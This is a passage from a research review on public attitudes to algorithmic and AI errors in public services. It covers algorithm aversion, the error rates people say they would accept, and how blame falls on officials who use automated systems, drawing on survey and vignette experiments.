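Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found some sign of such expectations. In late 2023 they asked people to estimate the chance that either ChatGPT or a randomly chosen person had correctly answered school maths questions. For ChatGPT, 43% of the estimates were exactly 100%, compared with 14% for the person. But maths is where people would most expect a computer to do well. The German survey respondents, who were thinking about tasks such as predicting reoffending, expected algorithms to make many mistakes.

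*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, cites an opposite theory from the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, who proposed in 1986 that people reject algorithms because they know algorithms will err but believe humans can be perfect.

The loan experiment by Mok and colleagues comes closest to testing the perfection explanation directly, and its result counts against that explanation. Ratings of the statistical model fell more after an error than ratings of the analyst did, even though the model had not started with higher ratings. Either participants did not expect much more of the model than of the analyst, or the rating scales failed to detect that they did.

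Perfection may matter more as people's goal for an algorithm than as what they expect of it. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a study in which people who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stuck with human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst interprets this as a kind of status quo bias, in which people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm is good enough when they should ask whether it is better. This would be a double standard in the strict sense, because people would hold the algorithm to a goal that they don't apply to human judgement.

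### Believing that machines don't learn

People may also forgive a human because they expect them to do better next time. In the original forecasting studies, participants thought algorithms were better than humans at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently, but that humans were much better at learning from mistakes.

In *Watch Me Improve* (2020), Berger, Adam and colleagues tested whether that belief matters. They asked 452 Americans to play the manager of a call centre and forecast the number of calls on a given day. After eight practice rounds, participants made a ninth forecast for a bonus. They then saw a forecast from either an "industry expert" or "prediction software" and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the advice, from 0% if they ignored it to 100% if they adopted it.

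Some participants saw the adviser's forecasts only in the ninth round, while others also saw them during practice. For half of this second group, the adviser's error stayed around 5.5%. For the other half, it fell from 12% in the first round to 4.5% in the eighth.

| What participants had seen of the adviser | Weight given to software | Weight given to human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.6% | 58.0% |
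| Errors without improvement | 39.9% | 64.2% |
| Errors with steady improvement | 63.6% | 54.9% |

Watching the software err without improving cut its influence almost in half. Watching it improve restored most of the lost influence, even though the improving software had made larger errors on average (6.3%) and both versions were equally accurate in the last practice round. Participants may have followed the trend and expected the ninth forecast to be better still. But the human expert gained no extra influence from the same trend, as one would expect if people assume that humans learn.

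The evidence for a double standard is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference between 39.9% and 64.2% was only marginally significant. The task also came from business, and the participants had a bonus at stake and could watch their adviser for eight rounds, whereas a claimant usually sees one decision. She will know that an agency's software has improved since last year only if the agency publishes its error rates, and even then she may care more about her own refusal than about the trend.

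### Preferring a chance of being exactly right

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, offer an explanation that doesn't assume people hold false beliefs about machines. Across nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before, which they call diminishing sensitivity to error. The step from a perfect forecast to a slightly wrong one therefore feels larger than the step from a bad forecast to a slightly worse one. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* explains that people will therefore accept more very bad forecasts in return for a better chance of very good ones.

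This can favour a less accurate human. Suppose a state estimates how many hours of home care people need each week. An algorithm is always 4 hours out. A caseworker is exactly right half the time and 10 hours out the other half, so her average error is 5 hours. Anyone who minds every hour of error equally should choose the algorithm.

Now suppose people's displeasure grows with the square root of the error. The first hour of error adds 1 unit of displeasure, but the tenth adds only about 0.16. The algorithm's 4-hour error causes √4 = 2 units every time. The caseworker causes no displeasure half the time and √10 ≈ 3.16 units the other half, which averages 1.58. People who react this way prefer the caseworker, although her errors are larger on average and some of her clients lose 10 hours of care.

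The preference should be strongest where outcomes are hard to predict. There, the best algorithm makes cautious predictions that are rarely exactly right, while a human who guesses more boldly will sometimes be exactly right. This could help explain why people in the forecasting studies abandoned the statistical model after seeing it make moderate errors.

Diminishing sensitivity can't explain why people judge software more harshly than a person for an identical mistake, though. On this account, an error of 4 hours causes 2 units of displeasure whether software or a caseworker makes it. It also explains little about decisions that are simply right or wrong, such as whether to refuse a claim, because those errors don't vary in size. If every wrong refusal causes the same displeasure, whoever makes fewer of them causes less in total. Diminishing sensitivity is more relevant when officials set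 an amount, such as care hours or the size of a repayment.

### Failing at something easy

Suppose again that software refuses a claim because it misread a clear payslip. Most people could read the payslip at a glance, so they may conclude that the software must be bad at anything harder. Dreyfuss and Raux call this human projection, the assumption that what is difficult for humans is also difficult for AI.

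To test it, they used 414 questions from international school maths tests. ChatGPT (a 2023 version) got 82% of them right, and did no better on the questions people find easy than on those they find hard. Participants assumed that it would, and their average estimate of its chances fell from about 90% on the easiest questions to about 65% on the hardest. They also lost more confidence in it when they learned that it had failed an easy question than when it had failed a hard one. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expect an AI system's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't.

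The effect was even stronger for confidence in humans. When a failed question was 10 percentage points easier (10 more test-takers in every 100 got it right), confidence in ChatGPT fell by a further 0.8 points, but confidence in a human fell by a further 1.6. So projection doesn't explain why people would judge the same easy mistake more harshly when a machine makes it. It can explain why a machine with the same error rate as a clerk might look worse. If the clerk's mistakes are mostly in complicated cases and some of the software's involve clear payslips, people will find more of the software's mistakes damning.

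A field experiment suggests that strange mistakes put people off. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expectant parents failed answers from a real parenting chatbot. Other parents had rated the answers in each pair as equally useless, but only one misunderstood the question in a way that a reasonable person might. Parents' belief in the chatbot's performance fell 80% further after the unreasonable answers. At the end, 39% of the parents who had seen those answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the rest.

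People don't always penalize a machine more for errors on easy tasks than for errors on hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, with its errors falling on either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five, but it did not differ significantly between errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) and errors on hard ones (25 cents). Perhaps participants could allow for the tool's trouble with simple diagrams because it was so obvious, whereas a claimant who receives a baffling refusal has no such pattern to go on.

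Mistakes that people can see for themselves may be especially damaging. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites earlier research in which people judged what an AI could see by what they could see themselves, and underestimated detectors that failed on images humans find easy. The nearest equivalent in a benefits office would be an AI misreading a document that the claimant can easily read.

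### Harm, unfairness and intention

The kind of damage may also matter. In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues compared Americans' reactions to dozens of scenarios in which either a human or a machine did the same thing. People tended to judge the machine more harshly for physical harm and the human more harshly for unfair treatment.

Hidalgo and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that people judge humans largely by their intentions and machines largely by outcomes. In one scenario, a tsunami is approaching, and a politician or an algorithm gambles on evacuating the whole town when a safer plan would save only part of it. If the gamble fails, people think worse of the algorithm, because they give it little credit for trying to save everyone. Intention counts against humans when they discriminate, because a recruiter who turns away minority applicants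 may be acting from prejudice, which people find harder to attribute to software.

Other research supports the finding on unfairness more clearly than the one on physical harm. Longoni and colleagues cite work in which discrimination by an algorithm caused less moral outrage than discrimination by a human. But they also cite experiments in which people found it more acceptable for an automated car to harm a pedestrian than for a driver to, the reverse of what Hidalgo and colleagues found. Even the finding on unfairness depends on what people are asked. In the loan experiment, errors that all fell on women hurt the statistical model's ratings more than the analyst's, so people may be less outraged by a biased machine and still think it a worse judge of borrowers.

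On this account, people judge a clerk who accidentally misreads a payslip more leniently than software that makes the same mistake, because the clerk meant well. But if a fraud check singles out one ethnic group, people might be harder on an official than on a program, especially if they suspect the official did it knowingly.

### Whether familiarity will help

Experience could correct both the expectation that machines are perfect and the belief that they can't learn. Someone who uses fallible AI every day should be less shocked when a government system makes a mistake. But the call-centre experiment shows that contact alone isn't enough. Seeing the software improve helped, but participants who watched it make errors at a steady rate trusted it much less than those who had never seen it work.

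Projection might also fade. In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues found signs that easy errors did put off people who rarely or never follow content about AI. But projection can persist even after a lot of practice. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI on maths tasks and saw the result of each. The best policy was to use the human for tasks that people find easy and the AI for those they find hard. Only 55% of participants settled on this policy when the AI had a name and a chatty manner, compared with 73% when it appeared as a plain "black box".

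The results for technology workers and for the knowledge test suggest that knowing more about AI doesn't stop people from generalising one algorithm's failure to others, but Longoni and colleagues note that their test did not cover everyday experience with products such as voice assistants. In another of their studies, with 400 participants, transference was stronger among people who felt less comfortable with new technology and not significant among the most comfortable. If that discomfort declines over time, transference may decline too, but the study found only a correlation. People could also learn to tell one government system from another, as they already do with clerks, though most citizens deal with too few systems to get much practice.

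Diminishing sensitivity gives no reason to expect change, because it is a preference about errors, not a mistaken belief about machines. People who want a chance of an exact answer will keep wanting it until algorithms are exactly right more often. Intention gives no reason to expect change either, since a citizen can use automated services for twenty years without coming to think that the software meant well.

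## How accurate must a machine be before people accept it?

An agency can find out how accurate the public would require a system to be before adopting it, when its mistakes have not yet harmed anyone. Researchers can ask people for the highest error rate they would accept, or have them choose between a machine and a human and work out how much better the machine must be to be chosen as often. Choices are usually better evidence, because people who can see the human's errors are less likely to compare the machine with perfection.

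### Choosing between a judge and an algorithm

Bansak and Paulson ran their experiment on pretrial release and bank loans in mid-2022. Respondents saw a short profile of each decision-maker, with three figures. In the pretrial scenario, the first was the "crime rate", the percentage of defendants who committed a crime after the decision-maker had mistakenly released them. The other two were false positive rates, the percentage of low-risk defendants wrongly kept in jail, with one rate for white defendants and one for minority defendants. Each figure was chosen at random between 10% and 50%. The loan profiles gave the matching figures for defaults and wrongly refused applicants, chosen between 0% and 10%.

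Respondents also read in the introduction that unequal false positive rates raise concerns about racial discrimination. The profiles didn't show the difference between the rates, so respondents who cared about it had to subtract one from the other themselves.

Each respondent saw only one type of pair: two humans, two algorithms, or one of each. The mixed pairs show which type of decision-maker people prefer, and the others show how much an error lowers the chance of selection when both are human or both are algorithms. The table gives the average effect of each figure on a profile's chance of selection across all pairs. The "whole range" columns multiply the effect of one point by the width of the range.

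| Effect on the chance of selection, in percentage points | Pretrial: one point worse | Pretrial: whole range (40 points) | Loans: one point worse | Loans: whole range (10 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | −1.1 | −44 | −4.3 | −43 |
| False positives, minority group | −0.8 | −32 | −3.6 | −36 |
| False positives, white group | −0.6 | −24 | −2.6 | −26 |
| Gap between the two groups | −0.2 | −8 | −0.8 | −8 |

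In the mixed pairs, these effects were almost identical for humans and algorithms, so the algorithm trailed by about the same amount whether both made few errors or many.

Bansak and Paulson estimate that an algorithm needs a crime rate 8 percentage points lower to make up for the preference for humans. When performance was equal on average, respondents chose the human 53.8% of the time and the algorithm 46.2%, a difference of 7.6 points. Lowering a profile's crime rate by one point raised its chance of selection by slightly less than 1 point. Dividing 7.6 by that effect gives the 8-point estimate.

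However, respondents had to choose either the algorithm or the human, so the human lost any support the algorithm gained. Each point off the algorithm's crime rate therefore closed the gap by about 2 points, not 1. The algorithm had 46.2% support and needed only 3.8 more points for an even split, so a crime rate about 4 points lower than the human's would have been enough.

The 8-point figure answers a different question. Take a judge with a crime rate of 30%, the middle of the range, and an algorithm with a rate of 22%. If the judge faced many randomly drawn algorithms, and the algorithm many randomly drawn judges, respondents would choose each of them about 54% of the time. But if the two faced each other, the algorithm would win by about 54 to 46, which is the lead that humans had when performance was equal. Bansak and Paulson are right that an 8-point advantage would win the algorithm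 a majority, but about half of that would bring it level. (Both calculations assume that a point matters equally anywhere in the range, and the researchers found that this was roughly true.)

The same correction could change one of their conclusions about racial fairness. They write that no reduction in the gap between groups could make up an algorithm's deficit in support, because the reduction would have to exceed 40 points, the largest gap possible in the experiment. But if the algorithm needs only 3.8 more points of support, and each one-point reduction in the gap adds 0.2, a reduction of about 19 points might be enough.

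Neither 4 nor 8 points is a safe guide for another service. A figure one percentage point worse reduced support for a profile about four times as much in the loan scenario as in the pretrial scenario, but moving from the best figure to the worst reduced support by nearly the same amount in both. This similarity holds in every row of the table. The scenarios differ in other ways too, but respondents seem to have judged each figure largely by comparing it with the others they saw. If crime rates had ranged from 1% to 5%, an advantage of less than half a point might have been enough for the algorithm to get as much support as a human official.

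Respondents also couldn't reject both decision-makers. Someone who thinks jailing even 5% of low-risk defendants by mistake is intolerable still had to choose between error rates of 10% or more. The experiment can therefore show how much better than a human a machine must be, but not whether people would find either good enough.

How much better the algorithm must be also depends on who is choosing. In the pretrial scenario, respondents who identified as Republicans preferred the human by 12.7 points, and Democrats by 4.5. If both groups cared about crime as much as the average respondent did, the algorithm would need a crime rate 6 or 7 points lower than the judge's for Republicans to like it equally, and 2 or 3 points lower for Democrats. By the same rough arithmetic, the rate would have to be about 14 points lower for people who believed that human decision-makers are fairer and better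 at keeping crime down. People who believed algorithms are fairer and better at this would like the two equally even if the algorithm's crime rate were about 6 points higher.

Beliefs about performance may not fully explain the preference for humans. In the loan scenario, more respondents thought algorithms were both fairer and better at preventing defaults (38%) than thought so of human managers (30%), yet respondents chose humans more often. Those who thought humans were better on both counts chose them 59% of the time, while those who thought algorithms were better on both chose algorithms only 54% of the time. Perhaps the first group held its belief more strongly, which the survey didn't measure. The survey also asked about beliefs after the ten choices, so some people may have given answers that fitted what they had just chosen.

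### Telling people that both perform equally well

Bambauer and Risch give a fuller account of the surveys that Brookings summarised in *Worse Than Human?*. They asked more than 4,000 Americans to imagine one of four decisions about themselves: whether they would receive a coffee-shop gift card, pay a fine for a traffic offence, get a bank loan or join a clinical trial. Each respondent first learned that a human or an algorithm, picked at random, would decide. They then read how the two compared and could keep their assigned decision-maker or switch to the other.

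When respondents didn't know the error rates and everything else was equal, 65% preferred the human to the algorithm. This fell to 60% when they were told that both had low error rates, but only to 64% when they were told that both had high ones. If people had preferred humans only because they expected algorithms to make more mistakes, either message should have brought the figure close to 50%. So respondents either didn't believe what they were told or had other reasons for preferring a human.

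Many people gave up their preference for a human decision-maker when the algorithm was more accurate, faster or cheaper. They also tended to keep whichever decision-maker they had started with. An agency that has already automated a service may therefore find more support for its system than one that asks the public first, even if the two systems are equally accurate.

The surveys don't show how much more accurate an algorithm needs to be, because respondents learned which decision-maker was more accurate but not by how much. Only one of the four decisions, the traffic fine, is a government decision, and Bambauer and Risch deliberately left out more serious ones such as criminal sentencing. Their respondents favoured humans slightly more when the stakes were higher.

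### Naming an acceptable error rate

People often demand much more accuracy when asked to name a limit than they would accept when choosing between options. In *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public in Sweden. About 225 physicians and 155 members of the public replied. Respondents read about AI that would assess chest pain, assess sore throats or detect heart attacks on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. For each task, they learned how well humans perform now, then gave the largest number of cases that the AI should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily.

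| Chest pain | Nurse's performance | AI: physicians' requirement | AI: public's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies correctly referred, out of 100 | 84 | 95 | 100 |
| Other patients referred unnecessarily, out of 100 | 66 | 50 | 50 |

Both groups wanted the AI to beat the human in all three tasks. According to the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, "many" members of the public wanted no missed cases, so the public's 100 is presumably a median and not an average. Some respondents may therefore have accepted less than perfection.

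These are high demands, but they aren't evidence of a double standard. The questionnaire presented the nurse's performance as a fact about current care, and respondents set limits only for the AI. Someone who wanted the AI to catch every emergency may have wanted the same from nurses, and may have been alarmed to read that they miss 16 in 100. The researchers could have tested this by asking half the sample to set limits for a newly hired nurse. Showing the nurse's result first also gave people a figure to improve on. Few are likely to read that humans catch 84 emergencies in 100 and then require only 80 from a new system.

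Respondents could also be strict about both kinds of error without having to trade one against the other. Rasmus Arvidsson points out in the university's article that an AI can easily catch every serious illness by declaring everyone ill. A real triage system that misses fewer emergencies will usually send more healthy people to hospital, unless it is better at distinguishing them from emergencies. Accuracy is also not the only reason to use such a system, and *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* acknowledges that even a modestly accurate one can be worth having if it saves staff time or gives more people access to care.

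Some people want a machine to be as accurate as the best human, not the typical one. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said that an AI system's error rate must match that of the best-performing dermatologist before doctors use it to support diagnosis. Most dermatologists would not meet that standard themselves. Similarly, if a benefits office asked the public to set an error limit, the limit might rule out software that makes fewer mistakes than the average caseworker but more than the best one.

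The Danish radiology poll asked about both humans and AI, and the average acceptable error rate was 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. The poll came about because a new algorithm for diagnosing knee arthritis misclassified its first patient, and the team realised they had never decided how many mistakes were acceptable. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* reports that human readers had disagreed with experts in 10 to 14% of cases in earlier research, and that the algorithm had been wrong in 13%. So staff accepted roughly the error rate that humans already had, but the AI would have had to about halve its error rate to meet their limit.

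This result is fragile, however. Forty-five people answered both questions, and the researchers excluded one who had allowed humans an error rate of 30% and AI 80%. That person may have misread the question, but including their answers would reduce the gap between the averages from 4.5 points to about 3.3. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the gap would then no longer be statistically significant. The poll also included secretaries and administrators, took place in a single department that was used to AI, and always asked about humans first. The result is more a reason to run a proper experiment than evidence of what patients would accept, let alone benefit claimants.

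The much larger German survey by Rebitschek and colleagues came closer to such an experiment. Respondents' average limits were 5 to 7 errors in 100, with no consistent difference between algorithms and human experts, but there were small double standards in opposite directions within the sample. People over 29 allowed humans one or two more errors per 100 predictions than they allowed algorithms, while younger people allowed algorithms about four more than humans. Respondents were also somewhat less tolerant of algorithms than of personnel managers when the task was identifying suitable job applicants.

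The limits were far too strict to meet. The reoffending questions named COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate an offender's risk of committing another crime. If a program like COMPAS ranks one person who reoffends and one who doesn't, it gives the reoffender the higher risk about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the researchers' simplified conversion, this is equivalent to misclassifying about 32 in 100 people who reoffend and 32 in 100 who don't. The answers of 61% of respondents implied that they overestimated the program's accuracy. Better information would therefore show many people that it falls even further short of their limit than they had thought.

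### What five errors in a hundred can mean

A limit on false positives can sound strict and still allow most accusations to be wrong. Rebitschek and colleagues calculated this for credit scoring in Germany, where about 21 in every 1,000 people fail to repay a debt within a year. The average limits set by respondents would require the algorithm to catch at least 20 of those 21, but would allow it to wrongly flag up to 58 of the 979 who do repay. At those limits, about three in four of the 78 people flagged would be flagged wrongly.

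The same limit has very different results when the problem is common. In the data the researchers used, about 306 in 1,000 offenders reoffended within four years. If a program misjudged 6% of those who reoffended and 6% of those who didn't, it would correctly flag about 288 people and wrongly flag about 42, so only about one in eight of the people flagged would not have reoffended.

People's answers to survey questions about fraud checks may depend on how the error rate is described. A respondent who accepts 5 wrongly flagged claimants per 100 honest ones may not realise that, if fraud is rare, most of the people under investigation will be honest. She might choose a much stricter program if asked how many innocent people she would accept among every 100 *investigated*. A survey that compares machines with officials needs to describe errors in the same terms for both, or a difference in wording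 could look like a double standard.

### Welfare, permits and policing

No published survey seems to have asked people to set comparable error limits for the software and the officials that handle welfare claims, tax returns or police identifications. The closest measure for welfare is from Dong and colleagues, who asked how many extra wrong rejections people would accept in exchange for a faster decision.

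In the first study, 987 Americans considered AI programs that would decide claims one to six weeks sooner than public servants, who took eight weeks, but would wrongly reject 5 to 30% more claims. For respondents giving their own view, each week saved made up for about 2.4 percentage points more wrong rejections. In the UK study of Universal Credit, where public servants took four weeks, each week saved made up for about 5 points.

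British respondents liked a program that was a week faster but made 5 points more errors about as much as one that matched public servants on both speed and accuracy. They slightly preferred the public servant even when the two matched, so these figures don't mean that they would approve of the faster, less accurate program. None of the programs made fewer wrong rejections than public servants did, so the studies can't show how much more accurate AI would have to be to overcome that preference.

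People may also have understood the numbers differently. In these two studies, respondents read that a program made, say, "10% more false rejections", but not how many the public servants made. If public servants wrongly reject 20 in 100 eligible applicants, 10% more could mean 22 or 30. In a later conjoint experiment, Dong and colleagues did give a figure for public servants, 30%, but they based it on what people commonly estimate because they found it hard to establish a realistic one. An agency that measured its own staff's errors could ask a much clearer question.

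In that experiment, people who claimed benefits gave waiting time about half as much weight as others did, but gave accuracy nearly the same weight. Taxpayers might therefore accept a fast, error-prone system when claimants would rather wait for a more accurate one. In the UK study, half the respondents read that claimants could ask a public servant to reconsider a rejection, but this made no significant difference to the trade-offs they accepted.

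In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked UK respondents to choose between two systems for processing visas or parking permits, in which the algorithm made 80%, 90% or 99% of its decisions correctly. People preferred the more accurate systems. The researchers had also predicted that people would forgive an inaccurate algorithm more readily if an official made a larger share of the decision, but they found little evidence of this. Every system used AI, and none of the descriptions said how often officials made the right decision, so the study doesn't show whether people would accept 90% accuracy from a human official.

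Haim and Yogev's *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* used a similar design with 1,213 American adults, who evaluated proposals for algorithms in government programs. The proposals varied in accuracy and other features, but again included no official to compare the algorithms with.

Police use of facial recognition is the one case in which a survey measured public support at specific levels of accuracy. The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, polled 3,151 internet users in December 2018. Futurism's *False Match* quotes one of the statements they rated, that police should be allowed to use the software to find suspects if it is correct 90% of the time. According to Biometric Update's *One in four Americans support strict government limits on facial recognition*, 39% supported police use if the software was 80% accurate and 59% if it was 100% accurate. The think tank belongs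 to an organisation that gets much of its funding from industry, so its choice of questions should be treated with some caution. The think tank also didn't ask how accurate a police officer or an eyewitness should be.

In the UK, research for the ICO, the data protection regulator, found that 53% of respondents considered technological accuracy a priority for regulating police facial recognition, compared with 35% for police training and 33% for freedom from bias. One focus group participant wanted the technology to be "like 100% accurate". But in the American poll, 41% of people did not support police use even if the software were perfectly accurate. Some of them may have been undecided or doubted that such software could exist, but greater accuracy would not persuade anyone who would reject a system that never makes a mistake.

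## Who gets the blame when a public body's system is wrong?

When software wrongly refuses a benefit claim, the claimant can blame the program, the company that wrote it, the caseworker who passed on its decision or the agency that chose to use it. Researchers have predicted that the officials involved will escape blame by pointing to the machine, but also that people will blame them both for the mistake and for letting a machine make it.

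### Cover for officials, or a second offence

Politicians and officials often try to avoid responsibility for unpopular decisions, which political scientists call blame avoidance. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, quote the legal scholar Surden on how an algorithm could help officials do this. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high automated risk score and the defendant then commits a crime, critics can point to the score. A judge who follows the score can cite it in her defence, so following it is safer for her whether or not it is accurate.

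Some officials seem to consider who will be blamed when they decide whether to follow an algorithm. Ozer and colleagues describe research by Albright, who found that Kentucky judges were about 50% more likely to make a lenient bail decision in a borderline case when the state's algorithm recommended leniency. Albright suggests that judges expected less blame for a release that went wrong if they had followed the algorithm, though they may also have thought its advice was good. A school therapist told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to overrule an AI system that had assessed a student as potentially suicidal, because he might be liable.

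The prediction of double blame assumes that people expect officials to use their own judgement. On that view, a judge who lets an algorithm decide has failed at her job even before a mistake reveals it. Telling the public that "the computer recommended it" would sound more like admitting that failure than excusing the mistake.

### Three experiments on public bodies

Researchers in China, the Netherlands and the United States have tested whether a machine's involvement changes how much people blame the authorities. Tao, Wan and Wen (2024), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information*, surveyed 1,098 Chinese citizens. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Ozer and colleagues ran two studies in the United States. All three teams used vignettes, with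 very different stories.

| | China | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | An administrative error | Discrimination against people with a migration background | A drunk driver on probation killed a pedestrian |
| What the machine did | Made the decision or assisted with it | Produced the discriminatory outcome | Advised a judge |
| Whom respondents judged | Government authorities | The police or a municipality | The judge |
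| Compared with no machine | Less blame | No less responsibility | Slightly more blame, or no difference |

The Chinese result supports the first prediction. Respondents blamed the authorities less when AI had made the error, or had only assisted, than when a human had made it. Tao and colleagues also varied whether respondents learned how deserving the victims were, and those who did blamed the authorities more. News reports about real failures usually include such details, so a survey that leaves them out may understate the blame an authority would face.

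Alon-Barkat and colleagues found no such relief from blame for Dutch public bodies. Busuioc and Weißmüller (2025) published their questionnaire as *On accountability of public agencies (automated vs non-automated decision-making)*. It went to one randomly chosen adult per household in a standing survey panel in March and April 2023, and 82% responded. The questions concerned a report that had revealed discrimination by the police or by a municipality. Respondents rated whether the organisation was responsible "to a great extent", was to blame, should be held accountable and should face consequences. They also rated whether the organisation, its analysts or the algorithm had intended to discriminate.

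Respondents held public bodies no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by humans. But they held the public body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside developer had. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could therefore leave a gap in accountability, since an agency may be held less responsible for a discriminatory system it buys than for one it builds.

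Ozer and colleagues tested Surden's scenario most fully. In their story, a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another crash. In the control version, the judge decides alone. In the others, an algorithm, an experienced probation officer or both advise her, and she either follows advice to grant probation or rejects advice to imprison the driver. Respondents rated the judge's blame from 1 (none at all) to 10 (a great deal).

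The first study used two samples representative of the US population, one of 923 people and one of 1,842. The researchers had predicted that people would blame a judge less for following the algorithm and more for rejecting it. Instead, participants blamed a judge who followed it more than one who decided alone, by 9% of the scale's length, or about 0.8 of a point. They also blamed a judge who rejected it more than one who decided alone, by 6% of the scale's length. The difference between following and rejecting was not statistically significant, so Surden's judge would have gained no protection by deferring to the score.

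These effects were small (*d* ranged from 0.16 to 0.28 across the kinds of advice), and none of the advice affected whether respondents would vote for the judge. Advice from the probation officer also raised blame by a similar amount, so any penalty for taking advice was not specific to advice from a machine.

In the second study, with 1,423 people, the effects pointed the same way but were no longer statistically significant. Some respondents thought the judge who followed the algorithm should have relied more on her own judgement, and they blamed her more. The researchers estimate that this belief accounted for about 66% of the effect of following the advice, but they caution that the estimate isn't robust, and the effect itself couldn't be distinguished from zero.

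Respondents who trusted experts most blamed the judge who rejected the advice about 33% more than those who trusted experts least did. Surden's fear may therefore be justified for part of the public. But only a minority of this sample trusted experts enough to blame her more than a judge who had decided alone.

In every version of the story, the judge wrongly releases someone dangerous (a false negative), so the experiment doesn't show whether an algorithm would shield a judge who jailed a harmless person. Wrongful detentions rarely come to light, because a defendant in jail has no chance to show that he would have behaved. The experiment does suggest that the Kentucky judges misread the public if they were counting on a lenient recommendation to protect them from blame.

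### Why the results might differ

The differences between the stories make it hard to explain why only the Chinese authorities benefited. Nobody seems to have tested the same story in more than one of these countries, so the explanations below rely on indirect evidence.

Blame may depend on the kind of error. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, summarises work by Bigman and colleagues on discrimination by companies. People felt less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminated than when a human did, and they were less inclined to blame the organisation, perhaps because they don't suspect software of prejudice.

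The same review describes the opposite pattern for ordinary mistakes. When a service robot's error costs customers money, people hold the robot less responsible than they would a human employee, but they hold the company more responsible, perhaps because they think the robot has little control over the task.

The experiments found neither of the effects that the research on companies would predict, which were less blame for Dutch public bodies when an algorithm discriminated and more blame for Chinese authorities when an AI made an administrative error. The kind of error may still matter in government, but in a different way. Perhaps people think a police force has a duty to treat citizens equally that it can't hand over to software, whereas they expect less of a firm.

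The difference between advice and full automation doesn't explain much either. An official who only receives advice has more control, so she should find it harder to blame the machine. That fits the American result, but the Chinese respondents were more lenient even when AI had only assisted.

A more informative difference may be that the American story concerned one judge who made the final decision herself, while the Chinese respondents judged government authorities as a whole. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* that working with AI can increase an individual's share of the responsibility. Their four studies, with about 1,800 participants, used stories in which a two-member team at a bank did something wrong while processing loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The stories didn't reveal which member was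 at fault. One member was always human, and the other was either a second human or an AI system.

Participants rated the human between 7 and 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the teammate was AI rather than another human. The gap was similar for a filing error (65 with an AI teammate, 54 with a human one) and for more serious misconduct (66 and 51). It appeared even when participants imagined themselves as the human being judged, although people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. Participants saw AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, which explained at least part of the gap. If the AI could only do what it had been set up to do, the human seemed to be the one who could have acted differently.

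The studies were not preregistered, and they concerned bank employees, not civil servants. They also measured only one person's responsibility, not the bank's. But if the result carries over to government, human oversight might protect an agency partly by shifting blame to the caseworker who reviews an automated system's decisions. She might take more blame than she would working with a human colleague, even while the agency as a whole takes less.

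The wording of the question could matter too, because "responsible" and "to blame" mean different things. An agency is responsible for its software because it chose to use it, even if everyone involved acted carefully, whereas blame usually implies that someone behaved badly. Albrecht, Korac and colleagues treat responsibility and sanctions as separate steps in *Responsibility attribution, rewards, and sanctions for public service outcomes*, a German experiment that did not involve AI. Someone might hold an official responsible without wanting to sanction them. So Chinese respondents could have blamed the authorities less while still considering them responsible. Wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because Ozer and colleagues asked directly about blame and found no reduction.

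The remaining possible explanation is that the studies took place in different countries. Ozer and colleagues found that Americans who trusted algorithms more tended to blame the judge less for following one, although this result fell just short of statistical significance. Chinese respondents in a separate survey on public AI, described below, reported high trust in both AI and the government. If respondents in Tao and colleagues' study were similar, they may have seen the use of AI as a sensible choice that happened to go wrong. The Dutch respondents answered not long after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which an algorithm had produced discriminatory results, and may have been less willing to accept an algorithm as an excuse. Differences between the countries seem the most plausible explanation of the three results, but this is a guess until someone runs the same vignette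 in several countries.

### Blame for the system, its developer and its user

People can blame both a machine and the humans behind it. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked 1,153 people in three studies to rate how much blame an AI system, its developer and its user (the organisation that relied on it) each deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 6. In the first study, a technology firm's AI system rejects a job applicant called Taylor. In the other two, a hospital's AI system classes Taylor as a non-critical patient, and Taylor waits eight hours and then either gets medication or dies.

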